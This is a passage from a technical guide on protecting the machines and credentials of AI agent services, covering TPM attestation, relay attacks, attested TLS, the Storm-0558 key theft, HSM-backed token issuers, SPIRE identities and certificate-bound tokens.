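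Since 136 measurements end up as a handful of hashes, the machine also keeps an event log, which lists each measurement and what it was for. The log is an ordinary file that an attacker can edit, but anyone can recalculate the register values from it and compare them with the values in the TPM. If they do not match, the log is wrong. 3mdeb (2020), a firmware company, published a short function that does the recalculation.

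Measured boot often stops before it reaches the agent service on machine A, which starts after the kernel. Linux's optional Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) measures programs as they start. An owner can also put the whole system in a read-only image and pass the image's hash to the kernel as an option, so that the measurement of the kernel's options also covers the agent service. Without either of these, an attacker can replace the agent service's code without changing any measurement.

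### One attestation, step by step

Measured boot only keeps a record, and an altered kernel runs just as well as an approved one. Somebody else has to read the record and refuse the machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's reference document on attestation, give names to the parties involved:

- The attester is the machine under examination, here machine A.
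- The verifier checks the evidence and reports the result.
- The relying party acts on the result. In the running example this is the issuer or machine B.
- The endorser, usually the hardware's maker, vouches for the attester's hardware and its keys.
- The reference value provider supplies the measurements of approved software. This may be a software vendor or the owner's own build system.

One attestation of machine A then goes like this:

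1. The build system calculates the measurements of the approved image, signs them and sends them to the verifier. This happens once per release.
2. Machine A asks the issuer for a certificate. The verifier sends A a fresh random value, called a nonce, and a list of registers.
3. A's TPM signs a quote over those registers and the nonce with its attestation key. Machine A sends back the quote and the event log.
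4. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the time the reply took. It recalculates the registers from the log, then compares the log entries with the reference values.
5. The verifier sends a signed result to the issuer, which signs a certificate, refuses, or grants narrower permissions.

If any check in step 4 fails, no one should trust the machine. Firmware and the kernel load in a fixed order, so the verifier can compare the final register value with the expected value and use the log only to diagnose a mismatch. Programs that start later load in varying order, so there may be no single correct value, and the verifier has to judge each log entry.

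In the steps above, the issuer gets the result from the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model, after an employer who contacts an applicant's references. In their passport model, machine A collects the signed result itself and shows it to any receiver that trusts the verifier. This is simpler for machine B, which would need to parse only one format and not have to contact the verifier during a call. But A can keep showing a result after its software has changed, so the result must expire soon after it is issued.

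A nonce requires a round trip for each attestation. One alternative is a signed timestamp, which needs a clock that the attacker cannot change. The other is an epoch ID, a value that a central service sends to every machine at intervals. Epoch IDs save work in a large fleet, but an attacker can replay evidence until the epoch ends.

A nonce shows only that the signature is recent. If machine A booted three months ago, its boot measurements are three months old and may not show an attacker who broke in after the boot.

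### TPM quotes and confidential VM reports

A confidential VM produces similar evidence, usually called a report, signed by the processor's security firmware or by a protected program from the processor's maker. The two kinds of evidence cover different software.

| | TPM quote | Confidential VM report |
|---|---|---|
| Software it covers | The machine's boot sequence, from the firmware onwards | The starting contents of one isolated guest |
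| Host's operating system | Included, and the relying party has to trust it | Left out, because the processor keeps it away from the guest's memory |
| Signing key | The TPM's attestation key | A key belonging to the processor or its attestation software |
| Usual gap | Programs that start after the kernel | Files that the guest loads after it starts |

An owner of physical servers can check a whole fleet with TPM quotes. A customer who rents machine B and does not want to trust the provider needs a confidential VM report, because the provider also runs any virtual TPM.

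Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that evidence can establish which model a server runs only if something measures the model file, and not every deployment does this. If machine B's guest loads its model from a disk after starting, somebody could substitute another model without changing the report. The guest's startup code should therefore check the model's hash against a value inside the measured image. GPUs need separate attestation evidence.

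### What a complete chain requires

Verifying the signature on a quote is only one of nine necessary checks. If any check is missing, the other eight can all pass and still mislead the issuer.

| Link | What has to be true | What an attacker gains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's root certificate | The verifier got it from the maker, not from the machine | Can invent a hardware maker and sign any measurements |
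| Genuine attestation key | Real hardware holds the key and uses it only for its own statements | Can write a false quote in software and get it signed |
| Complete measurements | Each stage measured the next, including its settings | Can hide changes in whatever the machine did not measure |
| Freshness | The evidence contains the verifier's nonce or an equivalent | Can replay a quote from before the machine changed |
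| Reference values | They match software that the owner currently approves | Can run altered or outdated software that passes |
| Trustworthy verifier | The attacker controls neither the verifier nor its signing key | Can get any machine approved |
| Current firmware | The TPM or processor has no known flaw that breaks attestation | Can extract keys or falsify measurements |
| Revocation | The verifier rejects keys known to be compromised | Can keep using a stolen attestation key |
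| Binding to the connection's key | The evidence concerns the machine and key at the other end | Can present a healthy machine's evidence as its own |

The reference values depend on the build process. If an attacker gets malicious code into the approved image, the measurements of that image become the reference values and every infected machine passes attestation. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that such attacks by insiders are especially hard to spot. They also advise against the older TPM 1.2, which supports only SHA-1. Attackers can construct two files with the same SHA-1 hash, so they could get one approved and install the other.

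Anyone who controls the verifier can control the attestation result, so the verifier should run on a separate machine from the host it checks. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party with stricter needs could require the verifier to attest itself before accepting its results.

AMD's confidential VMs let a verifier refuse firmware versions with known flaws, because the processor derives its signing key from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version. After an update, the processor signs with a different key, so the verifier can refuse the keys that belong to flawed versions. For TPMs, the verifier can check the firmware version in the attestation key's certificate, if the issuer recorded it at enrolment. Revocation deals with individual keys, such as one that somebody has extracted from a processor.

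### Relayed evidence and substituted keys

The last link in the table is the easiest to leave out, because every separate check can pass without it.

An attacker who has altered machine A's kernel and can also use the TPM on machine C, a healthy server in the same fleet, can make A appear healthy. When the verifier sends A a nonce, A forwards it to C and returns C's quote. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the measurements match the approved image. Fedorkow and colleagues call this the Asokan attack and prevent it by requiring the attestation key's certificate to carry the same serial number as the machine's identity certificate and to be signed by the same manufacturer. An issuer that used credential activation to enrol A already has a record of A's attestation key and can reject a quote signed by a different key.

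An attacker can also pair valid evidence from the right machine with the wrong key. *Key Attestation for Entity Attestation Tokens (EAT)* (Reddy, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that sends valid evidence about a protected environment along with a certificate request signed by a key from outside that environment. The evidence and the signature both pass the issuer's checks, so the issuer certifies a key that may be stored in an ordinary file.

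The remedy is to put the service's public key inside the evidence. In the draft from Reddy and colleagues, a token signed with the attestation key contains the verifier's nonce, the service's public key and properties of the private key, such as whether it is exportable. The verifier checks the token and the measurements, then confirms that the public key in the token matches the one in the certificate request. The signature on the request proves that the requester holds the private key. The protected environment must also have generated the key itself, as a TPM must have for any key with the `sensitiveDataOrigin` attribute set.

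For machine A, steps 4 and 5 of enrolment already provide this. The draft offers an equivalent for other hardware. In June 2026 it was still an individual proposal, not backed by a working group.

A confidential VM can do something similar today by putting a hash of the public key in its report, in a field for data that the guest chooses. The processor signs this field without interpreting it, so the hash shows only that the guest chose this key. The private key's safety depends on the guest's code, so the verifier must also check the measurements.

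Even when the issuer has made all these checks, machine A could start the approved image, obtain a certificate, then restart with an altered kernel and keep using the same key. Short-lived certificates limit how long this works. A stricter option is to create the service key with a policy that lets the TPM sign with it only while chosen registers hold approved values. Loading the altered kernel then changes one of those registers, so the TPM won't sign.

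An engineer can test the binding with two healthy machines, A and C. In the first test, the engineer answers A's nonce with a quote from C. In the second, the engineer sends A's valid evidence with a certificate request for a newly made software key. The issuer should refuse both.

### Attested TLS

When a host is attested at enrolment, anyone who relies on its certificate has to trust that the issuer did the checks. A caller sending sensitive prompts may want to check machine B's evidence itself, on the connection that will carry the prompts. Engineers call this attested TLS, after the protocol that encrypts the connection.

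*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can read a caller's prompt by placing a machine between the caller and the genuine model server. The caller accepts that machine and sends it the prompt. The attacker reads the prompt and passes it on to the real server, so the caller gets the right answer and nothing appears to be wrong.

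The details depend on the handshake, the exchange that opens a connection in TLS 1.3, the current version. The client and server pick temporary secrets, *x* and *y*, and send each other *gˣ* and *gʸ*. Both can then compute *gˣʸ* and derive the connection's keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only *gˣ* and *gʸ* cannot. The server signs the exchange with its certificate's private key, so somebody who has stolen that key can pick a new *y*, sign the exchange and pass as the server.

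A server can supply its evidence before, during or after the handshake.

The server can put the evidence in its certificate before the handshake. The client has not yet sent a fresh value at that point, so an attacker can replay old evidence, as Usama and Peg (2026) showed in a conference talk.

**During the handshake**, the client can send a nonce to prevent replay of the server's attestation evidence. But *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two designs that replace the ordinary certificate with evidence, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a, and found that an attacker could divert the client to a different server, because the evidence established what software the server ran but not whose server it was. Keeping the ordinary certificate alongside the evidence fixes this.

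A relay attack remains possible even with that fix. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of tying evidence to a handshake. These methods used the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake and combinations of these. None reliably tied the evidence to the keys that protect the application's data.

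Gu and colleagues describe a version of the attack. The attacker has stolen the private key that matches the public key identified in the evidence. The attacker picks a new *y* and signs the handshake with the stolen key. When the client sends its nonce, the attacker gets fresh evidence for the same public key from the real server. Every check passes, and the attacker can decrypt the connection.

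How much this matters depends on whether an attacker could get that private key, which should never leave the confidential VM. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for proving which organization owns a machine, treats designs that put the server's certificate in the evidence as robust and criticizes only those that include just a nonce. That is reasonable if the key stays secret. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues allow for the key leaking and point out that a key can also be guessable. For instance, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return poor random numbers while reporting success. Sardar and colleagues do not claim that this flaw exposed any attested TLS product.

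Several vendors have accepted the finding. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI acknowledges that its product was among those affected. The TLS-a draft was withdrawn on July 23, 2026, and in September the software company Privasys switched to evidence after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI implementation vulnerable that month.

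The proofs cover only a server that attests to a client. In the running example, they apply when the agent service checks machine B, but not when B checks A.

**After the handshake.** The two sides set up an ordinary TLS connection, then derive a value from its secret keys and include that value in the evidence. An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the client and the real server, with different secrets, so the real server's evidence does not match the client's connection. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies this approach. The client must wait to send its prompt until it has checked the evidence.

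Muhammad Usama Sardar led the analysis of handshake attestation and is also the lead author of this competing design. The vendors' responses make the criticism credible but do not show that the competing design is sound. In February 2026, Usama Sardar wrote that formal analysis of the design was still in progress.

The rival draft, *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026), keeps evidence in the handshake and is meant to support any attestation technology, in both directions. It also adds a way to repeat attestation later in the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues argue that this addition may stop relay attacks but makes attestation in the handshake unnecessary.

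Neither draft is close to being a standard. According to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, its working group on the subject had adopted only one document by September 2026, a description of use cases. The post-handshake draft reached version 05 on November 2 and was still an individual proposal when it appeared on the agenda of the IETF's November meeting.

Gu and colleagues built a third option, TLSLatch, which needs no changes to applications or certificates. It attests that the server's *gʸ* for the current connection came from inside the confidential VM and holds back the client's data until the client has verified this. A thief with the certificate's private key cannot get such evidence for their own *y*. In tests with one server and three client operating systems, small requests took 57% to 66% less time than with an existing design that nests one encrypted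 connection inside another.

TLSLatch does not stop an attacker who has the service's certificate key and a genuine confidential VM that passes the client's policy from receiving prompts in that VM. The client also needs to know who owns the machine, a problem that *TEE Anchor* addresses. Within one company, the inventory from enrolment serves the same purpose.

For most systems like the running example, attestation at enrolment is the better choice for now. It works with the TPM and ordinary mTLS, neither of which depends on an unfinished draft. Attested TLS is worth the extra risk and effort when the caller does not trust the issuer, for instance because the model provider runs it.

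### Updates that break attestation

An approved kernel update changes the measurements just as a malicious kernel would. Suppose certificates last an hour and the owner installs an update overnight on every machine that runs agents, but nobody has given the verifier the new reference values. Each machine restarts, fails its next attestation and cannot renew its certificate. Within about an hour, no agent can call the model server, although every machine is healthy.

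The owner should add the new reference values before the first machine updates. The verifier has to accept both versions during the rollout, and the owner should remove the old values when the rollout ends. If the old values remain, an attacker can boot the old kernel and use the flaw that the update fixed.

Calculating the values in advance can be difficult. Dasharo, an open-source firmware project, notes that some measurements change in response to a user's actions and that event logs rarely contain enough information to explain all of them. coreboot's *Measured Boot* describes a partial remedy in which the firmware puts data that changes between boots in a separate register, so that the owner can predict the values in the other registers. A verifier can also check individual log entries, which lets it ignore harmless changes that would make it reject the machine if it compared only final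 values.

It is safer to update one machine of each hardware model first and compare its event log with the predicted values. A new verifier can start by recording failures without acting on them. Once it enforces the checks, the owner needs a recovery procedure for machines that fail, such as having a person approve a one-hour certificate. An automatic fallback would let an attacker skip attestation by failing on purpose.

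If a key's register policy names the exact kernel, the TPM will not sign with that key after a kernel update until the owner authorizes the new values or enrols a new key. A policy that covers only PCR 7 keeps working after most kernel updates, but it accepts any kernel that the startup rules allow, including old ones with known flaws.

### Testing the verifier

To test the verifier, an engineer first starts machine A with the approved image and confirms that the issuer gives it a certificate. Without this step, a verifier that refuses every machine would appear to work.

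The engineer then makes a harmless change to something the measurements should cover, such as adding a kernel option, and restarts the machine. The issuer should refuse to issue a certificate, and the verifier should log the changed measurement as the reason. Repeating the test with a change to the agent service's own program shows whether the measurements cover that program too.

For the replay test, the engineer restores the approved image, attests the host successfully, and saves the quote and event log. When the verifier sends a new nonce, the engineer submits the saved copies. The signature and measurements are still correct, so the old nonce should be the only reason for refusal.

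Sokolov ran a small version of both tests with a TPM emulator and a simple verifier. The verifier accepted a fresh quote from the approved state, flagged a changed measurement that stood in for a different model, and refused an old quote sent in reply to a new nonce. This showed the protocol working but did not establish the security of any real hardware, so an owner has to repeat the tests on the actual machines and with the real issuer. The verifier may correctly report a failure, but an issuer still set to record failures without enforcing them will sign the certificate anyway.

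## Protecting the hosts that issue credentials

Machine B accepts a certificate or token because the issuer signed it, without inspecting machine A. An attacker who steals the issuer's key can therefore impersonate every service for as long as receivers trust that key. Stealing the agent service's key lets an attacker impersonate only that service, until the certificate expires or someone revokes it.

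Key-bound tokens do not prevent this. Such a token names a public key and works only when the caller proves possession of the matching private key, but a forger can create a new key pair, put the public key in a token and sign the token with the stolen issuer key. When machine B asks for proof of possession, the forger signs with the new private key. All of B's checks pass, and the forger never needs the key in A's TPM.

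The issuing host needs as much protection as the key, because an attacker who controls the host may be able to obtain signatures without seeing the key.

### The Storm-0558 forgeries

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558, which investigators linked to the Chinese government, broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

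The group had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. It used the key to sign its own tokens, so it didn't need anyone's password.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why a key meant for consumer accounts could open a government department's mail. In 2018, Microsoft began publishing its consumer and enterprise public keys at one shared address. Its software library checked that a token's signature was valid, but not that the right kind of key had made it. The mail developers moved to the shared address in 2022 and wrongly assumed that the library checked both.

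The key was also years past its planned retirement in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023. The next day it saw alerts from a custom rule and contacted Microsoft. The rule analyzed a mailbox-access log that came only with a more expensive license. Microsoft first suspected stolen devices or credentials. On June 26 it realized that the tokens were signed with its own key but had not been issued by its identity system. By July 3 it had revoked the key, cleared cached data that depended on it and fixed the validation flaw.

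Nobody has established how the group got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 it said the key most probably came from an April 2021 crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. In this explanation, staff moved the dump to a debugging environment, which the group reached through an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft issued a correction in March 2024, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure signing environment through operational errors and that the group then found it through the engineer's account.

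The Cyber Safety Review Board accepted that Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, but found no evidence connecting the intrusion to the key. Microsoft no longer had the logs that might have shown whether they were connected. It also could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft moved its token signing keys before it moved the machines that use them. In September 2024, it announced that the keys for consumer accounts and for Entra ID, its login service for organizations, were in HSMs and in memory that the Windows hypervisor isolates. It also automated rotation, the regular replacement of keys.

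In April 2025 Microsoft reported that it had moved the consumer signing service to confidential VMs and was moving the Entra ID signing service. Its planned changes had included protecting keys in memory as well as storing them in HSMs. This suggests that some signing keys are sometimes held outside an HSM. If so, the confidential VM protects the key as well as the program using it.

According to Microsoft, about 95% of the virtual machines that sign for Entra ID had moved by November 2025. The remaining 5% could still matter a great deal, because if they can use the same keys as the others, an attacker needs to compromise only one of them.

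Microsoft published its next progress report in July 2026. Neither of Microsoft's two summaries of it, *Securing our future* (2026) and *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), updates the 95% figure. They report that three of the program's objectives have reached their target and that isolation of credentials between environments is at 98.7%, up from about 98% in November. Microsoft also aims to move critical products to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029. This matters for issuers because a large enough quantum computer could calculate today's private signing keys from the public keys, and an HSM would not prevent it.

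A slide in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a presentation by Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, lists an "XKMS Token Signing Service" as 100% on confidential computing. The slide does not define XKMS, so it is weak evidence that the Entra ID migration is complete.

Microsoft has also worked on the validation flaw, which moving the key to an HSM would not have fixed. By November 2025, its standard libraries checked more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens that its own services receive, up from 90% of those for its apps in April.

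### What the US draft guidance asks for

In December 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), written with CISA and the National Security Agency. The guidance is for federal agencies and the cloud companies that serve them, and it is voluntary unless a government policy or a contract requires it. NIST took comments until January 30, 2026, and its website still lists the document as an initial public draft.

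The draft bases its requirements for protecting signing keys on how much harm a breach of the system could do, which US agencies rate as low, moderate or high impact. For moderate-impact systems, the key must be in hardware or a hardware-isolated environment, and for high-impact systems it must be in an HSM.

| Protection for the signing key | Impact levels allowed | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
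| HSM | Low, moderate, high | Strongest isolation and the most security features | Can be slower or more expensive |
| TPM or similar component in the server | Low, moderate | Resists tampering | Fewer features and less separation from the rest of the server |
| Confidential computing | Low, moderate | Can be faster or cheaper than dedicated hardware | More ways to attack it |
| Software isolation | Low | Scales easily and signs quickly | Easier to copy or leak the key |

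A TPM can be adequate for a small issuer. The Infineon chip in Sambrook and Sovio's tests took 341 milliseconds per signature. At that speed, one TPM can sign about 10,500 tokens an hour, enough for several thousand services that each need a new token every hour. But if 1,000 services restart together after an outage, the last one waits almost six minutes for its token. An HSM or several issuing hosts would shorten the wait.

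Galluzzo and Regenscheid also recommend a maximum time for signing with one key:

- 30 days for a cloud provider's key that covers several customers
- 3 months for a cloud provider's key that covers one customer
- 1 year for a key on an organization's own premises

If Storm-0558 took Microsoft's 2016 signing key in 2021, a 30-day limit would have made the key useless long before 2023, provided that receivers had also stopped accepting it. Microsoft no longer meant to sign new tokens with the key, but its mail system still accepted tokens signed with it.

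Replacing a key without an outage takes some planning. Suppose the issuer's tokens last an hour and receivers download its list of public keys once a day. The issuer adds the new public key to the list two days before it starts signing with the new private key, so that every receiver has it in time. It removes the old public key an hour after it last signs with the old private key, when the last old token has expired. Receivers may keep accepting the old key for up to another day, until they next download the list. This delay is harmless in a routine change, but after a theft the owner needs a way to make every receiver refresh its list immediately.

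The issuer also has to destroy every copy of the old private key, including backups. Software should do all of this on a schedule. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys because its manual process was risky.

### Why an HSM is not enough

A signing key that has never left an HSM cannot end up in a program's crash dump. The key's owner can check where it is. *Public Preview* (chenkaren, 2025) describes a feature of Microsoft's Managed HSM service that provides attestation data for a key, along with scripts for verifying the data.

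A hardware security module (HSM) signs whatever an authorized host sends it, which is usually only a hash of the token. The HSM cannot determine from the hash whom the token names, how long it lasts or whether anyone requested it. An attacker who takes over the issuing host can therefore write a token for any service and have the HSM sign its hash.

The SolarWinds attacks, discovered in December 2020, show that attackers target issuing hosts. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, the attackers compromised administrator accounts with access to Active Directory Federation Services, Microsoft software that signs login statements, and exposed its signing certificates. They then forged statements to read valuable email. If the signing keys had been in HSMs, the attackers could not have extracted them, but an administrator of the issuing host might still have been able to request signatures.

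Stealing the host's access to the HSM can be almost as useful to an attacker as stealing the key. Many HSMs authenticate clients with a password or a certificate. If that credential is stored in a file on the issuing host, an attacker can copy it to another machine that can reach the HSM and request signatures from there.

### Serving only an attested issuer

The owner can close that route by requiring the issuing host to pass attestation before it can use the HSM. In the general pattern Russinovich diagrams, a protected environment sends evidence to an attestation service, gets back a signed result, and presents it to a secret manager. The secret manager releases a secret from the HSM if the result meets the owner's policy. In Azure, the attestation service can be Azure Attestation, which checks evidence from TPMs and confidential environments against a configurable policy.

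What the owner chooses to release makes a difference. If the secret is the signing key, the issuer can sign at full processor speed, but the key is then in the memory of a confidential VM and no longer only in the HSM. Owners also use key release to give model servers the keys to encrypted models. For an issuer that signs a few thousand tokens an hour, it is safer to leave the signing key where it is and make access to the HSM conditional:

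1. The issuing host starts the approved build of the issuer in a confidential VM. The issuer creates a new key pair in the VM's memory for its connection to the HSM.
2. The host sends the verifier evidence that covers the software's measurements, a nonce and the new public key.
3. The verifier checks the evidence against the reference values. It signs a result that names the public key and expires after, say, ten minutes.
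4. The issuer opens an mTLS connection to the service in front of the HSM, using the new key, and presents the result.
5. That service checks the result and allows the issuer to do one thing, which is to request signatures with the token key. The issuer cannot export the key, create others or change the policy.
6. Before the ten minutes are up, the issuer attests again. If it fails, the service closes the connection.

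An attacker can no longer use the HSM from another machine, because the private key for the connection exists only in the VM's memory. An altered build of the issuer has different measurements, so it fails at step 3. An administrator of the physical host can stop the VM but cannot read its memory or produce signatures in its place.

The service in front of the HSM matters as much as the HSM, because attestation protects very little if an administrator can log in to that service and switch off the check. One answer is to isolate the service as well. Microsoft's *Key sovereignty, availability, performance, and scalability in Managed HSM* describes a design in which each customer gets three HSMs, in separate racks, connected to three enclaves, which are areas of memory that Intel processors isolate from the rest of the machine. Anyone who can change the verifier's reference values should also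 be treated as an administrator of the issuer, so changes to those values should need two people's approval.

Microsoft's licensing service combines an attested image, confidential VMs and Managed HSM. Microsoft's progress summaries on Entra ID do not mention whether the HSMs reject a signing machine that fails attestation, so the 95% figure does not show that Microsoft uses the full arrangement for Entra ID.

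The arrangement can also cause an outage. If the verifier fails, the issuer loses access to the HSM within ten minutes, and an hour later no service has a valid token, so the owner needs more than one verifier. The verifier and the HSM must not depend on tokens from this issuer, or nobody could restart the system after a complete shutdown. The issuing host can start without any token because its processor signs the attestation evidence.

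### Request checks, logs and narrower keys

Attestation shows that the approved issuer is running, but the issuer can still have a bug, and an attacker may find a way to make it sign something it shouldn't. Three further measures limit the damage.

The most direct safeguard is to have the issuer write every token itself, from its own records, rather than sign a finished token that a caller sends. When the agent service asks for access to the model server, the issuer takes the name from the agent service's attested identity, checks that this service may call that receiver, removes any permission the rules do not allow, and sets the token to expire within an hour. The code that makes these checks and calls the HSM should be small and separate from the code that handles network traffic, so that a flaw in the network code does not give an attacker direct access to signatures.

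A limit on signatures per hour is easy to add but gives less protection. If 200 services each renew an hourly token, a limit of 400 signatures per hour would stop an attacker from forging thousands of tokens, but a careful attacker may need only one.

Logging helps an owner find forged tokens. The issuer records every token it writes, and the HSM records every signature it makes. If the HSM's log includes the hash it signed, the owner can match the two logs and investigate any signature that has no corresponding token. Both logs should go to a system that the issuing host's administrators cannot change, or an attacker could add the missing entries.

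Matching the logs reveals misuse of the HSM, but using a copied key leaves no trace in the HSM's log, so the receivers have to help detect it. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Google gives each credential a unique identifier where it can and records it in a database, so it can confirm that it issued the credential when it comes back. Storm-0558's tokens would have failed such a check because Microsoft's identity system had no record of issuing them. In the running example, machine B would look up each new token once and cache the result until the token expires, so a service that sends thousands of calls with one token would cause a single lookup. The method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's tokens.

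The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions a simpler way to detect forged tokens, in which the issuer puts a private detail into its tokens that a forger may not know to copy. A forger who studies enough genuine tokens can reproduce the detail, so it is useful only as an extra warning. The board also recommends logging all access to signing keys and keeping the logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Under that rule, Microsoft would still have had its 2021 logs when it began investigating in 2023.

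The third measure is to limit where each key works. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call for keys that work only within the smallest reasonable group, such as one customer. An owner with a test system and a production system should have a separate key for each, so that a thief who takes the test key cannot use it to call the production model server.

Separate keys help only if receivers check which key signed a token, as well as whether the signature is valid, and each issuing host has access only to its own keys. Microsoft's mail system did not check which key had signed. If one host can use all the keys in the HSM, an attacker who controls that host can too. Microsoft describes restricting each isolated group of keys to the correct service identities, and said in November 2025 that it had done this kind of partitioning for many of its key types.

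### How the issuer checks its callers

A well-protected issuer can still give a token to the wrong program. To prevent this, it must identify both the machine a request comes from and the program that sent it. The usual open standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, which defines how to name a service and how to write that name into a certificate or token. SPIRE is its best-known implementation.

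SPIRE has a central server, which acts as an issuer, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI agents.) The agent service on machine A would get its identity like this:

1. The owner registers the agent service with the server. The entry gives the service's name, the machine that may run it and the properties that identify its process, such as the account it runs under.
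2. The helper on machine A starts and attests the machine to the server. It may use a TPM, or a signed document from the cloud platform. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and the entries for machine A.
3. The agent service connects to the helper through a local socket, a channel that only programs on the same machine can use. It sends no password or key.
4. The helper asks the operating system's kernel which process is at the other end of the socket. It then looks up that process's account and, if the owner has turned this on, the path and hash of its program file.
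5. If these match the entry, the helper creates a key pair and asks the server to sign a certificate for it. The certificate lasts an hour by default.
6. The helper passes the certificate and private key to the agent service, and replaces both well before the hour is up.

The agent service now has an identity without ever having had a stored secret, so worms like Shai-Hulud can't find one in files or environment variables. The service can use the certificate for mTLS with machine B or present it to another issuer to get a token.

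An administrator of machine A can deceive the helper because they control the kernel it relies on in step 4. However, they can only obtain certificates that machine A's entries allow. The server will not sign a certificate in the model server's name for a helper on machine A, because no entry permits it.

For the machine attestation in step 2, SPIRE also accepts a join token, a one-time secret that somebody copies to the new machine. Anyone who steals the token before it is used can enrol their own machine. SPIRE's built-in TPM method confirms that the machine holds a particular device key in its TPM, but does not check what software the machine started. An owner who wants that check has to add it, for example by issuing the device certificate only to machines that pass host attestation.

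Identifying the process is harder for AI agents than for many other programs. A large share of agents are Python scripts, and the program file for a Python script is the Python interpreter, whose path and hash are the same for every script on the machine. A registration entry that relies on them would give the agent service's identity to any Python program that requested it. The owner should run each agent under its own account or in its own container (a package that isolates a program and its files) and register that account or container.

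The private key in step 6 is in ordinary memory, so malware in the agent service's process can copy it and use it elsewhere for up to an hour. SPIRE alone therefore provides keys that are short-lived but not hardware-bound. An owner who wants both can have the issuer accept the SPIRE identity as proof of which program is asking, but sign a certificate only if machine A has attested that the service's key is in its TPM.

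The SPIRE server needs the same protection as any other issuer, because its signing key can create an identity for any service it covers. The server can keep that key on disk or in memory, but a cloud provider's key service, which SPIRE supports through plug-ins, is the better choice. The owner can then use attestation to restrict access to the key.

### Testing the issuer

The engineer should test whether an unapproved build of the issuer can obtain a signature. The test should use a separate key that has the same access policy as the real one but that no production receiver trusts, so that it can't produce a working token if the policy is wrong.

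The engineer starts the approved build and confirms that it can get a test token signed. The engineer then makes a harmless change to the issuer, such as rewording a log message, and starts the new build on the same host with the same account and network access. The new build's request for a signature should fail, and the verifier should log the changed measurement as the reason.

The engineer then tries to get a signature without going through the issuer. In one attempt, the engineer copies the approved build's unexpired attestation result to another machine and uses it there to request a signature. The request should fail because that machine lacks the private key named in the result. In another, the engineer logs in as an HSM administrator and requests a signature directly. This attempt is the most likely to succeed, because HSM administrators often have broad permissions left over from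 the initial setup. If it succeeds, an attacker with that login can forge tokens without access to the issuing host, and the owner should remove the permission and run the test again.

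## Binding tokens to a key and checking them at the receiver

Suppose the agent service on machine A keeps its key in a TPM, the issuer has attested the machine's software, and the issuer's own signing key is safe. The agent service uses its TPM key to request a token, and the issuer returns a bearer token. Machine B receives only that token, which works from any machine that can reach B. The TPM stops a thief from requesting more tokens from another machine, but it doesn't stop the thief from using a token already stolen.

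OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* describes a system partway between bearer tokens and bound ones. A program authenticates with a client certificate, whose private key could be in a TPM, and gets a token that lasts at most an hour. It must also present an accepted certificate when it calls the API. But OpenAI verifies the certificate and the token independently, and nothing in the token refers to the certificate. A thief therefore can't use a stolen token alone, but could combine it with a different accepted certificate, perhaps one from a poorly protected test machine at the same company.

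To close this gap, the issuer has to write the caller's key into the token, and the receiver has to check it. Two OAuth extensions define how to do this.

### Certificate-bound tokens

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues specify certificate-bound tokens in *RFC 8705*. The agent service connects to the issuer over mTLS, so the issuer sees its certificate and knows that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a hash of that certificate in the token. In the running example, the token's contents might look like this:

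```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.internal",
  "sub": "agent-service",
  "aud": "model-server",
  "scope": "model.generate",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "cnf": {
    "x5t#S256": "A4DtL2JmUMhAsvJj5tKyn64SqzmuXbMrJa0n761y5v0"
  }
}
```

The first six fields give the issuer, the caller, the receiver, the permissions, and the times of issue and expiry, which are an hour apart. The `cnf` field, short for confirmation, binds the token to a key. It contains the SHA-256 hash of the certificate in a compact text encoding. *RFC 8705* includes the certificate that produces this hash, so engineers can use it to test their own calculation. The issuer's signature covers the whole token, so a thief cannot delete the `cnf` field or substitute another certificate's hash.

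Machine B then makes these checks, in this order:

1. While the connection opens, B asks for a client certificate. Machine A's TPM signs a value derived from the connection, and B's TLS software checks the signature with the certificate's public key.
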